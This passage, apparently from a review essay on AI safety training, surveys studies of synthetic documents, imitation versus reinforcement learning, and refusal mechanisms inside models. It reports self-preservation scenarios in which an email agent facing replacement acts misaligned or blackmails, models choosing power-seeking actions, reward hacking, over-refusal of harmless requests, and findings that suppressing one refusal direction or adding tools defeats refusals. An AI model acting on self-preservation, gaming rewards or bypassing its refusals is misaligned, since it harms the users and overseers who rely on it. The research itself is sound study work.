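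Li and colleagues also tried the method on scenarios in which an AI working as a company's email agent learns that the company may replace it. The documents combined with fine-tuning on simple conversations cut misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on answers that included written reasoning, cut it to 48% and 14% respectively. The documents discussed fear of being shut down and the temptation to let ends justify means, so they were close to the tests in subject, though not in format.

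The researchers also varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a similar result than without them. For Qwen3-32B, the factor was about 60 without written reasoning and 10 with it.

These factors don't count the documents. If an example averages 500 tokens, 80,000 examples come to 40 million tokens, so a developer who no longer needed nearly all of them would use about as many tokens on documents instead. The documents are probably cheaper to generate than good examples in some cases, but the total amount of text needn't fall. The curves also come from one training run at each size. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B got close to zero misalignment without any documents, so adding examples eventually worked about as well as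 adding documents, at least on tests this easy.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the documents work because they contain explanations. They started with five rules and expanded them in two ways to about the same length, adding either the reasons behind each rule or more detailed subrules. Both expansions improved behaviour, but reasons were better at preventing models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, reasons cut this misuse from 20% to 2%, while subrules cut it to 12%. Explaining the reasons seems to help, but some of the benefit comes from saying more about what the rules mean.

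### Documents added during pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* describes an experiment that used more compute, in which researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. For one version, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs that choose the right action when the stakes are high. All versions then had the same post-training, which was based on Olmo 3's data and included 150,000 safety examples.

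In the tests, the model chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to an AI that wanted power or survival. After post-training, and with a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the version with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version without them.

Those 150,000 safety examples had surprisingly little effect on the ordinary version, which had chosen the misaligned action 45% of the time before post-training. The researchers suggest this is because most of the examples concern toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the tests concern deception and power-seeking by the AI. Even a large safety dataset seems to have little effect on a kind of behaviour it doesn't cover.

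One per cent comes to about 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.8 per parameter, which is more than the roughly 4 billion used in all of post-training. But the researchers got almost the same result from 500 million tokens of documents by putting them at the very end of pretraining. After post-training, the model trained this way also chose the misaligned action 9% of the time. In this case, the timing of the documents made up for having far fewer of them.

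The researchers also rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, but 881 million tokens of these stories had much less effect than the documents. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's success with stories. The researchers suggest that novels are mostly plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply the lesson of a gentle story to a high-stakes decision.

Another possible reason is that the documents closely matched the tests. The researchers wrote about 2,800 documents for each question in the main set. They wrote none for a second set of questions, based on textbooks, but the documents still cut misaligned choices on those questions from 40% to 6% before post-training. The models had therefore learned more than the answers to particular questions, though both sets came from writing about AI safety.

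The strangest result came from a version that was trained on the same amount of text about AIs behaving badly. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, more often than the ordinary version, as expected. After post-training, with the same helpful-and-harmless prompt, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version.

The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. That doesn't explain why versions trained on the bad documents only late in pretraining stayed at 42–43% after post-training. The version trained on them throughout also became less misaligned early in the second stage of pretraining, while they were still in its training data. The researchers did only one run of each kind, so chance may have played a part. For now, the result gives reason to doubt that the effect of text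 about bad AIs is always proportional to its amount.

Documents also have limits. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that its good documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether synthetic documents could stop a model that learns to exploit its rewards from becoming misaligned more widely. The model's answers to questions suggested that it had accepted the belief in the documents, but reinforcement learning still misaligned it. In a control experiment, documents did change what the model learned from rewards when they introduced a new association instead of overriding an old one. The cheese experiment was probably easy for the same reason, since few models already have firm views on how cheese relates to politics.

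### Imitation and reward

Most of these experiments trained models by imitation. Kutasov and colleagues mention seeing similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. But other researchers have argued that models memorise when trained by imitation and learn general rules when trained with rewards.

The best-known evidence comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which compares fine-tuning by imitation (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while imitation lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation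 task, they replaced compass directions with instructions such as "left" and "right" for the test. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation lowered it to 1.3%.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues traced much of this failure to the training prompts. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After imitation training with fixed instructions, a Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the four moves. When they scored its answers to the renamed puzzles by the old names, it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed during training.

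Naming the moves with random words in each training example, and explaining those words in the prompt, raised success with unfamiliar names to between 84% and 92%. This is another case where varying a cue made a model stop relying on it.

Varied prompts didn't help with harder puzzles, so Lin and colleagues added worked reasoning to the examples. With both changes, the model solved at least 97% of puzzles with renamed moves, compared with 55–76% for reinforcement learning, and 40% of the hardest puzzles, compared with 10%. But the worked reasoning came from another model that they had trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, so the imitating model was partly copying what the other had learned that way. Some of their reinforcement learning runs were also weak. The Llama version solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles it had trained on.

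Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that the amount of data explains much of the gap between how well reinforcement learning and imitation generalise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Training the model to imitate one correct solution per problem did worse on them, even though it matched reinforcement learning on maths.

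In that comparison, reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem. When Hou and colleagues trained the imitation model on as many correct solutions as the rewarded model had found, about 39,000, most of the gap disappeared. Adding 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the total number of attempts, closed it. When they also mixed in some solutions from a stronger model, imitation outperformed reinforcement learning.

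With one solution per problem, the model also generalised better when trained on solutions written by a version of itself that had undergone reinforcement learning than when trained on solutions written by the stronger model.

Some of the measured difference may come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model trained on the stronger model's solutions scored 1.1%, while the one trained with rewards scored 45.7%. Random guessing would score much higher than 1.1%, so the first model was probably giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read. This test alone adds 3.7 points to the difference between the two models' averages over twelve tasks.

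Hou and colleagues also examined why more solutions helped by having another model label the methods in each one. They found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often in unrelated tasks. More solutions therefore helped at least partly by adding variety, which fits the earlier finding by Raventós and colleagues that a network's behaviour on new tasks depended on how many different tasks it had been trained on.

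There is less evidence on safety itself. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that imitating safety examples written by DeepSeek-R1 helped a model derived from DeepSeek more than it helped a model from another family. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), models trained by imitation to use tools often chose the wrong tool when tool names were misleading. Models trained with rewards made this mistake less often, though they also got worse as training continued.

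Changing the content of the training examples can improve generalisation without a change of method. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) compared ordinary imitation of refusals with imitation of answers that express a safe role, and found that the second carried over better to unfamiliar safety tests. So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that imitation produces patches and rewards produce principles. Rewards do have a practical advantage, because the model tries many different answers during training, while a developer who writes examples has to supply that variety deliberately.

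### What token counts can still predict

The 3 million tokens of advice cut misalignment as much as the 85 million tokens of scenarios, so a prediction from token count alone would have been off by a factor of 28. The error is probably larger for ordinary filtered transcripts, where 30 million tokens cut the misalignment rate by only 32%. If each further 30 million had cut the rate by the same proportion, reaching 1% would have taken about 240 million tokens, 80 times as many as in the advice set.

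A factor of 28 is tiny compared with the gap between pretraining and safety data, and these results don't change the conclusion that a model has room to memorise either dataset. But predicting generalisation requires distinguishing between safety datasets, and ranking them by token count can give the wrong order. The rewriting step is even harder for the ratio argument to explain, because it reduced misalignment from 19% to 1% without changing the kind of question or who was asking.

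The earlier formula for when a rule becomes more compact than a list can account for this, because fewer examples are needed when the rule explains more of each answer. If the rule explains 28 bits of a well-argued answer but only 1 bit of an answer that just avoids doing harm, the number of examples needed is 28 times smaller for well-argued answers. Nobody has measured these quantities for Anthropic's data, so the example shows only that a factor of that size needs no special explanation.

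The amount of safety data better predicts how far it generalises when the kind of data stays the same. Training on about three times as many well-reasoned scenarios cut misalignment from 3% to 1%, and larger collections of documents kept reducing blackmail. With plain refusals, adding more examples seems to stop helping early. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues that having refusals make up about 5% of the training examples is often enough for a model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

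More data can also supply rare situations that a small dataset would miss, as it did with rare methods in maths. The number of different situations in a dataset, together with how much new information each answer gives the model, might therefore predict generalisation better than the number of tokens. None of these studies measured this for a safety dataset, but developers could estimate the new information with fairly little compute from the probability that the model assigns to each answer before training.

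## What the internals of safety-trained models show

A behavioural test can show that a model refuses a request in chat and carries it out with tools, but not what happens inside the model. Researchers have therefore compared models' weights before and after safety training and studied activations, the numbers a model computes for each token as it processes a prompt.

Their results bear on three questions: how much safety training changes a model, how many mechanisms produce its refusals, and how wide a range of dangerous requests triggers those mechanisms. Only the range of requests distinguishes a patch from a general rule. A small change or a single mechanism doesn't prove that safety training is superficial, because a general rule could also be small and work through one mechanism.

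### How much safety training changes

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used an artificial language in which the researchers could decide exactly what was unsafe. Each input combined operators, which specify what to do (such as "design" in English), with operands, which specify what to do it to (such as "bicycle"). Danger usually depends on the combination, since designing a bicycle and describing the history of bombs are harmless, but designing a bomb is not. In the artificial language, the operands were strings of symbols generated by a grammar, and each operator used a fixed rule to replace every symbol with another. Small transformers first learned the language, then learned to follow instructions, and finally learned to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" symbol.

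The researchers compared three training methods for this last stage. In supervised safety fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the preferred answer. Unlearning adds training to make the unsafe answer less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the preferred answer over the unsafe one more strongly than it did before.

All three methods (imitation, DPO and unlearning) made only small changes to the weights, taking a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW. Jain and colleagues found that ΔW had a clear effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. It moved the activations for unsafe inputs in ways that W alone could hardly produce, so they formed a separate cluster. A single direction (a fixed pattern across the activations) came to account for about 62% of the variation within the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% in the safe one. DPO and unlearning separated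 the clusters more than imitation did. Scaling up ΔW made the imitation-trained model more robust without spoiling its answers to safe inputs.

The artificial setup may exaggerate how simple the mechanism is, because training a model to give the same answer to every unsafe input encourages a single dominant direction. Jain and colleagues also found similar clusters in the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they compared those with the pretrained versions, so the comparison captures the effects of all post-training, not just safety training.

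A change this small could be a patch or a general rule. By the earlier estimates, either would fit easily in a low-rank adapter if it uses features the model already has.

Much of the effect of safety training is also on the first few tokens of an answer. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, credit Qi and colleagues with first defining this "shallow" alignment. A refusal has to differ from a helpful answer at the start, but once an answer opens with "I can't help with that", a pretrained model can predict much of the rest, so training has little to change there. This is true whether the model refuses on principle or because of a keyword. However, a model trained to refuse only at the start may not stop when a harmful answer is already under way.

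### How many mechanisms produce refusals

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusals in each chat model they tested depended largely on one internal direction. Suppressing it stopped most refusals, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests.

This is evidence that models don't store refusals as a list of separate cases. If each refusal had its own route to the output, suppressing one direction would remove only a few of them.

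The result does not show what triggers the shared mechanism. Similarly, cutting the wire to a fire siren silences it and pressing the test button sounds it, whether the siren is connected to smoke detectors in every room or only to one in the kitchen. Neither test reveals where the detectors are.

According to *Minionese* (2026), later work by Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, rather than a single one, that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some were safety refusals, such as those concerning crime or hate speech. Others involved requests with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or harmless requests that the model wrongly refused. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically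 had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest.

Yet strengthening any of these directions changed how often the models refused by much the same amount. The refusals differed mainly in wording, which could express moral disapproval or confusion, or remind the user that the assistant is not human. Joad and colleagues broke the directions down into features and found a small set that recurred across the kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds. In a mixed test, a direction built from all 11 kinds controlled between 70% and 87% of refusals, while most directions built from one kind controlled less than a quarter. This suggests that refusal is closer to one mechanism with variations than to 11 separate patches.

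The single-direction result may not hold for every model. When Gupta and colleagues tried to reproduce it, removing the direction lowered refusals in Command R 7B and, more weakly, in two other models, but raised them in Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 27B. Their method of choosing a layer may partly explain the mixed results, since only the Command R direction passed the quality check used in the original work.

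Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety and found none. In five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters, they identified the directions in which alignment training had changed the weights most, then trained the models further on maths problems, harmful answers, or a mixture of the two. Changes along those directions improved maths more than changes along random ones, but they also increased harmfulness more. Removing those directions from what a model had learned from the mixture reduced its maths gains and its harmfulness together. The directions therefore seem to matter for learning in general.

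Ponkshe and colleagues also found that activations from two collections of harmful prompts did not consistently resemble each other more than they resembled activations from maths prompts. A refusal direction could still exist, because they compared the directions that accounted for most of the activity, and a direction can control a behaviour while accounting for very little activity. Conversely, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in Olmo 3 the direction that varied most in a contrast between requests had almost no effect on refusal, although it was the direction most closely associated with harm.

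The lack of a separate safety subspace is more relevant to how long safety behavior lasts than to how broadly it applies. If safety shares its most influential directions with everything else a model learns, later training can hardly avoid affecting them, whether the safety behavior is a patch or a general rule.

### Refusal circuits under three training methods

Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to teach pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse. In the first, the models imitated plain answers, and in the second, they imitated answers that began with reasoning about whether the request was safe. Both methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The third method, ORPO, trained the models to prefer one answer to another and needed a different set of 11,179 prompts.

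The researchers then traced each model's refusal circuit, the components that most influence whether it refuses. These can be attention heads, which move information between tokens, or MLP layers, which process each token separately. In Llama, the most influential component was an attention head after plain imitation and an MLP layer after training with reasoning. Qwen relied mainly on MLP layers under every method. In all three models, the refusal directions produced by plain imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning.

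Nguyen and colleagues also tested the models on harmful requests, some of them disguised, and on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model answered and the percentage of harmless ones it refused.

| Training | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused | Gemma: harmful answered | Gemma: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful answered | Qwen: harmless refused |
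|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 65.5 | 6.0 | 72.1 | 0.4 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Plain imitation | 34.3 | 59.6 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Imitation with reasoning | 6.7 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

The models trained by plain imitation refused many harmless requests and still answered some harmful ones, as one would expect if they had learned a crude cue. Adding reasoning to the training answers reduced both errors in every model, with the same prompts. This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the content of an answer can matter more than the number of examples. But reasoning also makes the training answers longer and lets the model work through a request before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the model learned from each example. The researchers also identified refusals of harmless requests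 by matching phrases, which may have missed some or wrongly counted others.

The circuits did not predict these results well, because knowing which components carry out a refusal does not tell us which requests will activate them. After training with reasoning, Gemma's circuit was structurally closer to Llama's than to the circuits the other two methods produced in Gemma. Yet Gemma refused 0.8% of the harmless requests and Llama refused 42.8%.

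### How widely refusal responds

To refuse a dangerous request, a model has to detect the harm and then turn that detection into a refusal, and either step can fail. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of a user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. Activations after the chat formatting that follows the instruction clustered by whether the model refused, and the two groupings did not always match. Refusal also depended partly on the formatting. Removing it lowered the share of harmful instructions refused from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2 7B.

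In their artificial language, Jain and colleagues tested operators that never appeared in the safety data but did exactly the same thing as operators that did, much as a dangerous request might arrive in a language the safety data lacked. When the model carried out an unsafe instruction containing one of these new operators, ΔW had barely responded and the activations resembled those for safe inputs. The mechanism for refusing was still there, but it detected too narrow a range of unsafe inputs. The researchers analysed only cases where refusal had failed, so the activations don't show how common these failures were. The small model also had no concept of harm before safety training, because "unsafe" was a label the researchers had assigned to certain combinations.

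*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could detect harmful requests from the internal activity of five pretrained Mamba models, which are not transformers. Its scores were between 0.89 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Joad and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Kissane and colleagues that pretrained models already refuse to a substantial degree and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them. Pretraining therefore seems to supply much of the ability to detect harmful requests, as the selection view predicts, and safety training has to connect it to refusal.

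That connection can depend heavily on context. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the same harmful requests in chat and with tools. The models refused between 73% and nearly 100% of the requests in chat, but only 10% to 79% when told to act through a tool. A system prompt that encouraged tool use had little effect when no tools were available. Showing the models the relevant tools while telling them to answer in ordinary prose still produced 35% to 88% of the full drop in refusals.

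The models still had the information that the requests were harmful when tools were present. A direction estimated from chats separated harmful from harmless requests, with scores between 0.76 and 0.91. But at the same measured level of harm, the models refused less often with tools than without them. Among the third of harmful requests with the weakest harm signal, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. Refusal seemed to have a harm threshold that rose when tools were present.

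A refusal threshold that moves with context fits neither the simplest patch nor a fully general rule. With a strict chat-only patch, the models would never refuse when using tools, but most of them still refused many requests, especially those with a strong harm signal. A general rule should not become more permissive just because the model can carry out the harmful action. The measurements aren't perfectly matched, because a program checked the tool calls while another model judged the chat answers, and the wording differed slightly. Rodríguez and colleagues also can't tell which stage of training created the difference.

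Gupta and colleagues found that a weakened refusal signal only partly explains unsafe tool calls in their own models. Activity along the refusal direction was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five, and weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls in all of them. Restoring that activity to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of those calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no tool call at all.

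The evidence on languages also suggests that a model can use the same refusal mechanism across languages even when inputs in some of them activate it only weakly. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that refusal directions derived from English, German, Chinese and Thai controlled refusals in other languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) repeated the test with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The English direction worked in all three, but directions derived from Bashkir and Tajik, where the model's safety behaviour was already weak, had no reliable effect in any language, including their own.

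A model may detect harm in a language even if its refusals in that language are weak. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the directions for harm in English and several Indian languages had a similarity of about 0.90. The activity that produced refusals came in later layers and lay along different directions, so similar detection could coexist with uneven refusal. In such cases, safety data in the neglected language would mainly have to connect detection to refusal, which may take few examples. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with only ten examples in a model that had lost them, though that model had made the connection before.
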